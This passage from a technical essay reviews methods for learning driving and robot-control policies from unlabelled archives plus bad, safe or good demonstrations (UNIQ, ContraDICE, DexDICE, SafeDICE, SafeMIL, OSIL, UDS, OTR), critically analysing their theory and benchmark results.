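One option is to make that choice and accept the risk. Soft optimality is a reasonable first approximation for professional drivers, and it reduces the ambiguity in the reward to potential shaping. But a wrong choice will not show up as a poor fit. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy with positive probability for every action is soft-optimal for some reward, so a driver's habitual mistake is interpreted as something the driver wanted. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat such wrong assumptions about the demonstrator as a separate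 problem from ambiguity.

Another reply is to learn people's biases from tasks where their goal is known, which Rohin Shah and colleagues explored in 2019. A driving instructor could ask drivers to stop exactly at a line, measure how late they brake, and correct for this in the logs. This method uses knowledge of the goal that doesn't come from the behaviour, so it is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone is not enough. It also assumes that drivers make the same errors when nobody has set them a task.

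### What a "bad" label adds

A label on a crash log is outside information of this kind. Suppose it means that the marked logs have a lower average return than the archive. Then the reward must satisfy

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(d_U(s,a) - d_N(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a) > 0.$$

If $r$ satisfies this inequality, $-r$ violates it, so the label rules out the reversed reward. It also rules out a reward of zero. As with SafeMIL's large bags, the bad share doesn't matter under the mixture equation, because the same rewards satisfy the inequality for any share below 1.

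The comparison with the archive is essential because, if "bad" only meant a return below some unknown threshold, a reward of zero and a threshold of 1 would fit every crash log.

Even with the comparison, a single inequality excludes only half of the possible rewards. At the amber light, with frequencies of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for good drivers and (0.2, 0.05, 0.75) for bad ones, the condition becomes

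$$0.4\,r_{\text{brake}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{coast}} - 0.65\,r_{\text{accelerate}} > 0.$$

Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 correctly pass. Rewards of 3, 0 and 1 also pass, although they make accelerating better than coasting. Requiring each crash log separately to fall below the archive's average would give more inequalities, but those from 50 similar crashes would be similar and so add little.

Labels on whole trajectories also give no information about potential shaping. Along a trajectory that runs to a true end, the shaping terms telescope to $\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping changes the returns of all trajectories from the same starting state by the same amount. If the crash logs and the archive start in the same mix of states, shaping has no effect on the inequality. Even if the manufacturer labelled every log it owns, it would not learn whether $b$ would have a probability of 0.55 or 0.75 after the roadworks.

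Labels on short clips might better distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, because a clip can stop before the shaping terms cancel. A reviewer who compared taking $b$ in $s_0$ with taking the first action in $s_1$ would find them equal under the original reward, where both earn 1, but not under the shaped one, where they earn 1 and 2. This works only if reviewers judge the reward within the clip. If they judge regret, as Contrastive Preference Learning assumes, clips give no more information about shaping than whole trajectories do, because shaping leaves every advantage unchanged.

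Finally, marking a log is also behaviour, so using the labels still requires the normative assumption that reviewers mark as bad what they consider bad. Without it, a reviewer who wanted crashes and always marked the opposite of what they meant could not be distinguished from an honest reviewer who wanted to avoid crashes, because both would produce the same labels. This assumption is much easier to accept than the assumption that everyone in the archive drives as they would wish to.

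## Whether bad examples are enough without good ones

A bad example shows that one action is wrong but may not show which of the others is right. Suppose a driver at a junction has ten possible actions, exactly one of them right, and no reason to favour any beforehand. Learning which action is right provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, while learning that one particular action is wrong provides only $\log_2(10/9) \approx 0.15$ bits. With only two possible actions, either label provides one bit, so a bad example is as useful as a good one.

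How much a learner can learn from bad examples therefore depends on how many alternatives they leave. An archive reduces that number, because the learner can ignore actions that don't appear in it. Many experiments reduce it further by recording the archive from just two policies, one good and one bad. This setup is close to the two-action case, so it favours learning from bad examples.

### What UNIQ gives up for safety

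Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ, which trains a policy to behave differently from the bad data, on four tasks from the Safety-Gym simulator. In these tasks, a simple robot (Point) or a car that is harder to control (Car) has to reach a goal or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They trained a reckless policy that ignored costs and a cautious one that tried to respect a cost limit. They then mixed 1,600 reckless trajectories with 1,600, 400 or 100 cautious ones, so that 50%, 80% or 94% of the mix was reckless. The trajectories marked as bad were reckless ones that broke the limit.

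Each cell below gives the return, then the cost. Behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn imitate the whole dataset. IPL, the preference-based method, treats every unlabelled trajectory as better than every non-preferred one.

| Task | Bad share | Cloning | IQ-Learn | IPL | DWBC | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 50% | 27 / 43 | 27 / 44 | 27 / 54 | 27 / 33 | 27 / 36 | 21 / 24 |
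| | 80% | 27 / 49 | 27 / 47 | 27 / 53 | 27 / 46 | 27 / 47 | 23 / 27 |
| | 94% | 27 / 51 | 44 / 56 | 27 / 54 | 27 / 50 | 27 / 51 | 26 / 41 |
| Car-Goal | 50% | 32 / 43 | 32 / 42 | 34 / 51 | 28 / 31 | 30 / 36 | 21 / 15 |
| | 80% | 34 / 52 | 34 / 50 | 35 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 34 / 51 | 28 / 31 |
| | 94% | 35 / 56 | 35 / 55 | 35 / 56 | 35 / 55 | 35 / 56 | 34 / 53 |
| Point-Button | 50% | 26 / 93 | 26 / 93 | 27 / 115 | 22 / 62 | 23 / 67 | 9 / 12 |
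| | 80% | 29 / 119 | 30 / 123 | 29 / 122 | 28 / 113 | 29 / 115 | 10 / 19 |
| | 94% | 31 / 131 | 31 / 129 | 30 / 130 | 30 / 132 | 30 / 129 | 15 / 56 |
| Car-Button | 50% | 14 / 132 | 14 / 127 | 18 / 166 | 10 / 101 | 12 / 116 | 2 / 36 |
| | 80% | 21 / 191 | 21 / 189 | 23 / 210 | 19 / 178 | 21 / 198 | 5 / 66 |
| | 94% | 25 / 224 | 24 / 230 | 25 / 230 | 24 / 221 | 25 / 233 | 14 / 144 |

(The IQ-Learn return of 44 is probably unreliable. Its standard deviation is 29, and no other method exceeded 27.1 on Point-Goal.)

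UNIQ had the lowest cost and the lowest return in all twelve rows. It was the only method whose average cost met the limit (50 for Car-Button and 25 for the other tasks), which it did in five rows. On Point-Button with a bad share of 50%, UNIQ had a cost of 12.2 and a return of 8.8, while DWBC had a cost of 61.5 and a return of 22.0. UNIQ is the better of the two there only if avoiding one unit of cost is worth more than 0.27 units of return.

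On Car-Goal with a bad share of 94%, UNIQ's cost of 53.1 barely differed from DWBC's 55.3, possibly because the two source policies were too similar on this task. The reckless policy's average cost was about three times the cautious one's on Car-Goal (62 against 21), but about five times on Point-Button (130 against 24).

IPL did worse than plain cloning, which ignores the labels. With a bad share of 50%, IPL had the highest cost on all four tasks, including 114.5 on Point-Button, compared with 92.9 for plain cloning. An uninformative reward would have left the policy close to plain cloning, so IPL apparently learned a reward that favoured the reckless behaviour.

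Hoang and colleagues explain UNIQ's low returns on the button tasks by saying that avoiding the bad actions leaves no high-return options. Their own results contradict this. They also cloned the cautious trajectories alone, which would require labels on all the good data, and the resulting policy earned more than UNIQ on every task with a bad share of 50%:

| Task | UNIQ | Cloning only cautious data | Cost of the cautious clone when parked part of the time |
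|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 20.7 / 23.5 | 25.9 / 26.0 | 20.8 |
| Car-Goal | 21.0 / 15.4 | 26.2 / 23.6 | 18.9 |
| Point-Button | 8.8 / 12.2 | 16.4 / 29.1 | 15.6 |
| Car-Button | 2.3 / 35.9 | 4.4 / 56.7 | 29.6 |

UNIQ had lower costs than the cautious clone, but its returns were also 20% to 48% lower. Leaving the robot parked some of the time would lower both too. For comparison, the last column shows the cost of running the cautious clone just often enough to match UNIQ's return, assuming that a parked robot has no return and no cost. UNIQ's cost is lower than this on two tasks and higher on the other two. Without any labelled good trajectories, UNIQ achieves roughly the same trade-off between return and cost as the cautious clone, which is impressive, but its extra caution is about as useful as running the clone less often.

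Average cost also doesn't show how bad the worst runs are. On Point-Button with a bad share of 50%, the tenth of UNIQ's runs with the highest costs averaged 61.5, well above the limit of 25. On Point-Goal, that figure was 101.0 for UNIQ and 90.1 for DWBC, although UNIQ had the lower average cost.

Avoidance had almost no downside in another test, where two simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Bad trajectories made up 80% of the data, and the researchers labelled as few as one bad trajectory. With that one label, UNIQ's return on Half-Cheetah was 2,755, while the cautious policy that supplied the good data averaged 2,751. UNIQ never broke the limit, whereas SafeDICE's speed-violation score was 576 and DWBC's was 823. On Ant, UNIQ's return was 2,841 against the cautious policy's 2,830, with a slightly lower violation score.

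The number of alternatives to the bad behaviour probably explains much of the difference. A robot that must not run too fast can run more slowly, and the archive contains examples of this. But if the bad examples show reckless button-pressing, a robot could press the buttons carefully, wander about or do nothing, and all three differ from the bad data.

All these figures come from the 2024 preprint. In *No Experts, No Problem*, the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, Hoang and colleagues again report that the method consistently outperforms the alternatives. As the title suggests, the method uses no trajectories labelled as expert, but the archives in the preprint's experiments contained at least 100 good trajectories.

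### What bad examples add to one good one

The ContraDICE experiments start with a single labelled expert trajectory. Hoang and colleagues used 18 datasets of simulated locomotion, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. Each locomotion dataset combined a large collection of random or mediocre trajectories with 30 unlabelled expert ones, and the ten trajectories labelled as bad came from the random or mediocre collection. The other datasets were built the same way. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

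| Labelled trajectories | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cloning the archive | 26.4 |
| 1 good | ReCOIL, an earlier method | 56.6 |
| 1 good | ContraDICE without bad data | 78.8 |
| 10 bad | SafeDICE | 19.5 |
| 1 good, 10 bad | DWBC, adapted to use both | 9.2 |
| 1 good, 10 bad | ContraDICE | 94.1 |

Adding the bad trajectories improved ContraDICE on all 18 datasets, but the gains varied widely. The median was about 9 points, and five datasets accounted for two-thirds of the total gain. The largest gain, from 34.5 to 92.1, was on a task in which a simulated hand moves a ball to a target. Bad trajectories helped little where the good trajectory had already produced near-expert performance. On one door-opening dataset, for example, the score rose from 104.7 to 105.0.

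Some of the improvement may not come from the bad data. In ContraDICE's reward, the density ratio for good data has the exponent $1/(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the push away from bad behaviour. The version without bad data sets $\kappa = 0$, which removes the ratio for bad data but also lowers the exponent to 1. At $\kappa = 0.5$ it is 2, so a step three times as common in the good data gets a factor of 9 instead of 3. The full method therefore also rewards resemblance to the expert more sharply, and the researchers chose $\kappa$ separately for each task. Testing a version that keeps the higher exponent but drops the ratio for bad data would separate the two effects.

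The comparison with SafeDICE is uneven because SafeDICE received no examples labelled good. This cannot fully explain its low score, since cloning the archive used no labels at all and scored higher. The adapted DWBC shows that having labelled examples of both kinds is not enough for a high score either, although Hoang and colleagues devised that adaptation themselves and describe it as simple.

The main comparison doesn't include UNIQ, or a version of ContraDICE given bad examples but no good one. It therefore measures how much bad examples add to a good one, but not how well they work without one. *DualCOIL*, presented at ICML 2026, has almost the same abstract as the ContraDICE paper and appears to be its conference version under a new name.

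### Labelling safety and skill separately

DexDICE, published in November 2026, uses no bad examples. Seo and colleagues argue that trajectories which are both safe and skilful are hard to collect, whereas it is easier to record some people driving carefully and others driving fast. Write $d_S$ for the occupancy of the safe trajectories and $d_P$ for that of the high-performing ones. DexDICE solves

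$$\min_d\; D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d_P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ wherever }\; d_S(s,a) = 0.$$

The policy imitates the fast drivers but is limited to actions that the careful drivers sometimes take. An unlabelled archive provides more examples of what actions lead to.

Suppose fast drivers brake, coast and accelerate at an amber light with frequencies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while careful drivers do so with frequencies 0.95, 0.05 and 0. DexDICE removes accelerating and keeps the fast drivers' proportions for the rest, so it brakes 40% of the time and coasts 60%. A policy that matched both groups with equal weight would brake 78% of the time, because it would copy how often careful drivers brake and coast as well as their avoidance of accelerating. The constraint can also be too permissive. If careful drivers coast only when the road behind them is clear, and the recorded state omits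 the road behind, DexDICE will also coast when that road isn't clear.

Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this policy never enters the unsafe region, with high probability. The argument begins with a classifier that separates safe from unlabelled data. On steps that safe demonstrators never take, its ideal output is zero. If its error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, its actual output on those steps is at most $\varepsilon$, so any cutoff above $\varepsilon$ rejects them all. The cutoff comes from the safe data and may reject a fraction $\kappa_S$ of safe steps. For the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta_0$, the theorem requires

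$$\kappa_S > \kappa_0 + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_0)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of safe steps and $\kappa_0$ is the fraction of them that even an ideal classifier would score low.

This condition is hard to meet with the amount of data in the experiments. Seo and colleagues set $\kappa_S = 0.01$ and used ten safe trajectories. If each has 1,000 steps, the square root is 0.0136 at 95% confidence, which is too large even when $\kappa_0 = 0$. The inequality holds only at confidence levels below 73%. The theorem also assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps are dependent.

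It also requires every step in the safe data to be safe. In the benchmark, a trajectory counts as safe if its total cost stays below 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so it may contain unsafe steps.

The trained policy also differs from the ideal one. Training enforces the constraint by multiplying the weight of accepted steps by $e^\lambda$, so rejected steps keep some weight at any finite $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 3$, the policy in the amber-light example would still accelerate 5% of the time. The final policy also draws its actions from a bell curve, which gives every action some probability. Seo and colleagues reduce the problem by moving each proposed action into the accepted region before the robot takes it. They acknowledge that this can't always work, because the robot may reach a state with no accepted action.

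The evidence for DexDICE is therefore mainly experimental. The researchers labelled ten safe and ten high-performing trajectories for each of 38 simulated tasks. They called a policy safe if its average cost was within the task's limit. The table compares DexDICE with two other methods. One is DemoDICE, adapted to match both kinds of labelled data. The other is TraC, a safe reinforcement learning method that received rewards and costs estimated from the same labels.

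| Method | Safe tasks, out of 38 | Highest return among safe methods | Return on nine driving tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the high-performing data | 5 | 1 | 0.76 |
| TraC | 29 | 9 | 0.23 |
| DemoDICE, adapted | 32 | 9 | 0.33 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 | 0.50 |

DexDICE was safe about as often as the adapted DemoDICE and usually earned more reward. But on the nine driving tasks, DexDICE was safe on seven, while the adapted DemoDICE and TraC were safe on all nine. In separate tests, DexDICE performed poorly when it had only two safe trajectories, or when only 5% of the high-performing trajectories were safe.

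Seo and colleagues also tested the methods on a wheeled robot. One person steered it around two obstacles with a joystick and recorded ten aggressive runs, ten conservative ones and 94 others. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. Cloning the conservative runs succeeded eight times, took 36.0 seconds on average and spent 3.8% of the time too close. A version of DemoDICE that also used the unlabelled runs succeeded eight times, took 15.9 seconds on average and spent 0.7% of the time too close.

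Ten trials per method are too few to show which is more reliable. If DexDICE and DemoDICE were equally reliable, two failures in their twenty trials would both be DemoDICE's about 24% of the time. DexDICE's ten successes in ten trials are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

Examples of fast driving give the car manufacturer the goal that crash logs lack. Labelling safe and fast trajectories separately also makes it easier to adapt to rule changes. If a speed limit falls, the manufacturer has to relabel or replace its safe trajectories but can keep the fast ones. However, somebody must identify both kinds, whereas crash logs can be identified by the crash itself.

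### Which part of a failed trajectory was bad

Most of a typical crash log shows nothing wrong. UNIQ's experiments hardly test whether a learner can handle such logs, because the marked trajectories in Safety-Gym had average costs between 81 and 251, which means they broke the rules repeatedly.

Comparing crash logs with the archive keeps ordinary lane driving from being marked as bad, but the density ratio is less helpful just before impact. Suppose cars spend 1% of their time moving at high speed close behind a stopped vehicle in the crash logs, compared with 0.02% in the archive. In that state, 90% of drivers in the crash logs and 95% in the archive brake hard. The ratio $d_N/d_U$ is then 47 for braking hard and 100 for not braking, so both actions look very bad even though braking is right.

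This does little harm if the ratios are exact, because a policy chooses between the actions available in a state, and not braking has about twice the ratio of braking. A value function also lowers the weight on the real mistake, following too closely. But a neural network gives similar steps similar scores, so it may learn from these logs that hard braking is bad in general.

Another approach is to judge a step by its result. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, criticise methods that keep only steps resembling the expert's for discarding useful behaviour that looks different. Their method, ILID, checks whether a step leads to states that appear in expert data. A driver who skids and then steers back into the lane does something that no expert log contains but ends up where experts drive, so ILID can keep the recovery and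 discard the skid.

This needs good examples to define the destination. It also doesn't work everywhere. In the ContraDICE comparison, ILID averaged 66.5 on the eight locomotion datasets but 1.1 on the eight with a simulated hand. CHALIDE likewise needs a standard of sound driving to find where a failed trajectory went wrong. The archive can provide one for ordinary driving, since most customers drive competently. It is much less help with skids, which few customers experience and fewer handle well.

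The manufacturer could instead ask people to find the mistakes. Fifty ten-minute logs last about eight hours, so a reviewer could watch all of them and mark where each drive began to go wrong. If each log contains five bad seconds, keeping only the final minute would raise the share of bad seconds from 0.8% to 8%, which would make the classifier's task easier. But trimming the logs would complicate SafeDICE, because the data left after subtraction would include drives cut off a minute before a crash. No policy produces such drives, so the value function would have to determine what a good driver does next.

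## What the unlabelled trajectories must contain

Crash logs show what to avoid, and the archive has to supply something to do instead. The main methods assume different things about it:

| Approach | Assumption about the unlabelled trajectories |
|---|---|
| SafeDICE | The bad part resembles the marked trajectories, and the rest is worth imitating |
| Pairs of bad and unlabelled trajectories | Mostly acceptable behaviour |
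| SafeMIL | High returns throughout, with each trajectory either safe or unsafe |
| OSIL | High returns throughout, with any level of cost |
| UNIQ | Recorded alternatives to the bad behaviour |

All of them also need coverage, meaning that the archive contains the states and actions a good policy would use.

### Why a missing action stays missing

Suppose no logged driver brakes at one junction; they all coast or accelerate. Coasting is worth 0. Braking might be worth 1, or −1 if the surface is slippery. The logs look the same in both cases, so any offline method learns the same policy in both. If that policy brakes with probability $p$, it falls $1-p$ short of the best policy in the first case and $p$ short in the second. One of these shortfalls is at least 1/2, whatever the method. Neither more logs from the same drivers nor true rewards for the recorded actions would help.

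Weighted cloning on such logs gives $p = 0$. A neural network might still brake, because drivers brake at similar junctions elsewhere, but this relies on a guess that the junctions are alike.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal condition that the ratio $d^*(s,a)/d_U(s,a)$ must be finite everywhere. Here $d^*$ is the occupancy of the best policy and $d_U$ is that of the unlabelled data. No single trajectory has to be good from start to finish, since a learner can combine pieces of several. However, a finite but large ratio can still leave too few useful examples. If the ratio is 1,000 for some necessary manoeuvre, 20,000 logs contain about as many examples of it as 20 logs from the best policy.

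### SafeDICE on its own benchmarks

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on three tasks from the Real-World RL suite (RWRL) and two from Safety Gym. They trained one policy that respected a safety constraint and one that ignored it, then mixed trajectories from both into an archive of 5,000 for Cartpole and 2,000 for each other task. They marked 80 bad trajectories for Cartpole, 10 for Walker and 50 for each of the others. The table gives average costs. Its last column shows how far SafeDICE moved from the cost of plain cloning toward the cost of the good data.

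| Task | Good data | Bad data | Cloning | DWBC | Preference-based | SafeDICE | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 72 | 317 | 184 | 190 | 230 | 155 | 26% |
| Walker | 56 | 378 | 152 | 106 | 128 | 69 | 87% |
| Quadruped | 97 | 324 | 178 | 167 | 170 | 148 | 37% |
| Point-Goal | 14 | 108 | 51 | 48 | 52 | 39 | 32% |
| Point-Button | 12 | 166 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 71 | 32% |

SafeDICE had the lowest cost on every task. On four of them, its return was within about two points of cloning's, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. On Point-Button, its return was 71 and cloning's was 89, but the good trajectories for that task had less than half the return of the bad ones, so imitating the good ones well should lower the return.

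Exact subtraction would close the whole gap, but SafeDICE came close to doing so only on Walker. Jang and colleagues varied the bad share on that task, testing 20%, 33%, 67% and 80%. SafeDICE beat its rivals at every share, and they conclude that it works regardless of the mixture. Walker is weak evidence for such a general conclusion because it is the task that suits SafeDICE best. In the UNIQ experiments, SafeDICE hardly improved on cloning at a bad share of 80%, and at 50% DWBC had a lower cost than SafeDICE on all four tasks, which reverses the ranking in the table. Poor tuning of DWBC in the original tests doesn't explain the reversal, since Jang and colleagues used the best of eight DWBC settings for each task.

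SafeDICE also tests whether the marked trajectories must be a representative sample of the bad ones. In a small grid world with two bad routes, the marked and unmarked data used the routes in different proportions, and the learned policy still avoided both. This cannot hold in general. Suppose half the archive is good, 40% takes bad route 1 and 10% takes bad route 2, while the marked trajectories are split evenly between the two bad routes. The smallest ratio of archive to marked frequency is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 times the marked frequencies from the archive removes route 2 completely but leaves route 1 with 0.3 of the remaining 0.8, so the policy takes route 1 37.5% of the time.

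### SafeMIL and the factor of 3.7

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six tasks from DSRL, a public collection of recordings for safe offline reinforcement learning. Each task had 50 trajectories marked as bad and 200 unlabelled ones. The unlabelled set mixed safe and unsafe trajectories, but they do not report what share was unsafe. They report costs and returns relative to COptiDICE, a method that received the true rewards and costs, so a cost of 0 or a return of 1 equals COptiDICE's.

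| Task | Cloning | DWBC | Preference-based | SafeDICE | SafeMIL | Return: cloning / SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 18.9 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 118.4 | 60.4 | 142.6 | 10.2 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 44.6 | 25.7 | 41.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Point-Circle2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 39.2 | 1.08 / 0.94 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 1.70 / 1.46 |
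| Point-Button1 | −10.7 | −15.4 | −15.1 | −11.1 | −10.3 | 1.02 / 0.95 |

SafeMIL clearly did best on three speed-limit tasks. But on Point-Circle2 its safety cost was eight times that of the preference-based method, and on Point-Button1 it was no safer than behavioural cloning.

The paper's headline claim is that SafeMIL performs 3.7 times better than the best baseline. This figure is the median, across six tasks, of the best baseline's relative cost divided by SafeMIL's. The six ratios were 29.88, 5.97, 5.54, 1.86, 0.51 and 0.12.

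These ratios depend heavily on COptiDICE's cost, which is treated as zero. Ant's ratio is 29.88 because SafeMIL's cost happened to be within one unit of COptiDICE's. If COptiDICE's cost had been 10 units lower on every task, Ant's ratio would be 3.3 and the median about 1.4, even though SafeMIL and its rivals behaved the same. On Point-Button1 every method was safer than COptiDICE, so the comparison there is between two negative numbers.

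COptiDICE is also a weak reference point. Burnwal and colleagues treat it as the best achievable combination of reward and safety, but plain cloning earned 1.7 times its return on Point-Goal1. In the SafeDICE paper, COptiDICE had a cost of 111 on Point-Button, compared with 98 for plain cloning.

### OSIL and trajectories of intermediate cost

SafeMIL's archive left out the middle half of the cost range. For OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues kept every DSRL trajectory that earned more than half the maximum return, whatever its cost. They drew the 50 marked trajectories at random from the 30% with the highest costs. On Walker, the average cost was 616 for the marked trajectories and 125 for the archive. On Swimmer, the averages were much closer, at 155 and 110. When an archive includes intermediate costs, the share of bad trajectories depends on where someone chooses to set the cutoff for "bad".

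OSIL was almost as safe as a constrained method trained with the true rewards and costs, and its average cost was nearly 2.8 times better than the best competing method's. That figure pools all six tasks on a scale where 0 is the constrained method's cost and 1 is the highest possible cost, so it too depends on the choice of zero. Neither paper compares OSIL with SafeMIL, and the two papers use different reference methods and data, so the 3.7 and 2.8 figures don't show which method is safer.

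OSIL performed about as well with its learned cost as with the true cost on the speed-limit tasks, but worse on Point-Circle2. On Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, policies trained on the learned cost had low cost but earned less reward than policies trained on the true cost, so a learned cost can make a policy too cautious. On Point-Circle2, OSIL still beat the competing methods when 20% of the marked trajectories were mislabelled, though it got worse as that share rose to 50%. It also got gradually worse as the archive shrank from 673 trajectories to 100.

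The assumption of high returns matters more. When Burnwal and colleagues added low-return trajectories to both the archive and the marked set, no method learned a safe policy on either task they tried. They point out that a robot can get a low return by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and that 50 marked examples cannot represent all of these behaviours as well as the unsafe ones. Because both datasets changed, the experiment doesn't show what happens when only the archive contains mediocre driving, as the manufacturer's does.

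In these tests, SafeDICE scored about the same as plain cloning on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues suggest that intermediate costs violate its assumption of two clean types. That can't be the whole explanation, because the SafeMIL data contained two clean types and SafeDICE still had a higher cost than cloning on three of six tasks. The settings may also have contributed, since Jang and colleagues set the smoothness penalty on SafeDICE's classifier to 0.1 and both later papers set it to 10. The later papers also fixed DWBC's assumed bad share at 0.5 instead of tuning it. The leads of SafeMIL and OSIL come from experiments in their own papers, which ran the rival methods with these settings.

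### Putting rewards on the archive

A company that has a few good trajectories, or rewards for some of its data, can assign rewards to its unlabelled trajectories and then run ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

The simplest way to use unlabelled data is to give every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls this unlabelled data sharing, or UDS. If the lowest reward is 0 and a fraction $f$ of the records of some step carry their true reward $r$, the average recorded reward is $fr$. When $f$ is the same for every step, all rewards shrink by the same factor and stay in the same order. Suppose braking is worth 1 and coasting 0.5. If 5% of the records of each carry a reward, the averages are 0.05 and 0.025. If instead 2% of braking records and 10% of coasting records carry one, the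 averages are 0.02 and 0.05, and coasting wrongly looks better.

The added data reduce sampling error, and this reduction can outweigh the bias. Yu and colleagues prove a bound in which sampling error grows with the square of the effective task length but the bias grows only linearly, so long tasks benefit most. They tested UDS on Hopper with 10,000 reward-labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones. The reweighted version keeps only unlabelled steps with high estimated values.

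| Rewarded data | Unlabelled data | Rewarded data only | UDS | UDS, reweighted | True rewards throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
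| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

The false zeros hurt performance in the fourth row, where true rewards would have raised the score. In the second row, true rewards gave the same low score, so the mediocre data caused it. In the bottom row, the policy came close to expert performance even though every expert step carried a reward of zero. It cannot have identified the expert steps from the rewards, but offline methods stay close to their data, and 99% of these data came from an expert.

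If rewards cannot be negative, labelling the unlabelled steps with zero never overestimates their reward. A reward model learned from the labelled steps can overestimate, and training then steers the policy toward steps whose predicted reward is too high. On a maze task, UDS, which uses the zero label, scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for training on the rewarded data alone and 0 for using a learned reward predictor.

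*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) introduced ORIL, which needs good trajectories but no rewards. ORIL trains a classifier to distinguish the good trajectories from the unlabelled ones, correcting for good behaviour in the unlabelled set, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. The paper reports that ORIL consistently outperformed comparable behaviour cloning methods and improved with more unlabelled data.

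Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, avoid the classifier. Their method, OTR, matches the states of each unlabelled trajectory to those of a good one, at the lowest total distance. If $c$ is the distance between two states and $\mu^*_{t,k}$ the share of the matching that links step $t$ to step $k$ of the good trajectory, the reward is

$$r(s_t) = -\sum_k c(s_t, s^G_k)\,\mu^*_{t,k}.$$

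Suppose a good driver approaches a junction at speeds of 40, 20 and 0, and another driver at 40, 30 and 0. If distance is the difference in speed, the second driver's rewards are 0, −3.3 and 0, because each step has a third of the total weight. The matching ignores order, so a driver who accelerates from 0 through 20 to 40 would receive the maximum reward. The state must therefore also include the car's position.

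Luo and colleagues compared OTR, ORIL and UDS on nine locomotion datasets from D4RL, using the same offline learner for all three. They ran the rival methods themselves and picked the demonstrations by true return.

| Method | Average score, 1 demonstration | Average score, 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| UDS | 55.0 | 64.0 |
| DemoDICE | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| ORIL | 65.4 | 68.7 |
| OTR | 76.2 | 77.1 |

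The same learner scored 76.9 with the true rewards, and cloning the whole archive scored 51.9. ORIL's results were erratic. It outscored learning from the true rewards on some datasets but scored 29.7 on a mixed Hopper dataset where cloning scored 52.5. OTR was steadier, but it needs a relevant demonstration. If its only demonstration were a motorway drive, it would give competent town driving a low reward.

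### Good scores from wrong rewards

A good score on these benchmarks may be weak evidence of the reward's quality, as Shin and colleagues found with constant rewards. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or negated true rewards. On many datasets the policies still did well, sometimes better than with the true rewards.

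Their explanation is that many offline methods are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to anything the data don't cover, and that in most of the Hopper and Walker datasets a recording stops when the robot falls. A pessimistic learner treats what follows a fall as unknown, so it avoids falling, which usually earns a good score. In the Half-Cheetah datasets every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so this advantage disappears, and wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. The best evidence for OTR therefore comes from the mixed Half-Cheetah dataset, where it scored 89.6, compared with 63.0 for UDS and 55.2 for cloning.

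Crash logs also stop early. If the learner treats a log that ends with a parked car as having ended normally, pessimism would discourage crashing even without a reward. It would not discourage running red lights without crashing, because those logs continue.

The same research gives a reason to be careful with large, varied archives. More coverage raises the best performance a learner could reach, but it also gives the learner more ways to act while staying within the data, so mistakes in the reward matter more. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally gave worse results than true ones on datasets recorded from many different policies. For safety, they suggest narrowing the data. They deleted every step with a nonzero cost from a safety benchmark and ran unmodified offline methods on the rest. These methods did about as well as the best specialised ones, except on circling tasks.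 The manufacturer would have to use a learned cost to choose which steps to delete, so any dangerous steps that the learned cost missed would stay in the data.

### Archives from many drivers

Recent work also uses information about who produced each recording. *Imitating the Imperfect* treats each demonstrator as a mixture of the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions. With bad shares $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, two drivers' occupancies differ by

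$$d_1 - d_2 = (\eta_2-\eta_1)(d_G - d_N).$$

Comparing the drivers therefore separates good actions from bad ones but doesn't show which group is good. The method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator, alternates between scoring actions and estimating each demonstrator's mix of good and bad, and asks an expert about at least one example to determine which group is good. The paper reports results comparable to training on only the good data, even when 85% to 95% of every demonstrator's behaviour was bad.

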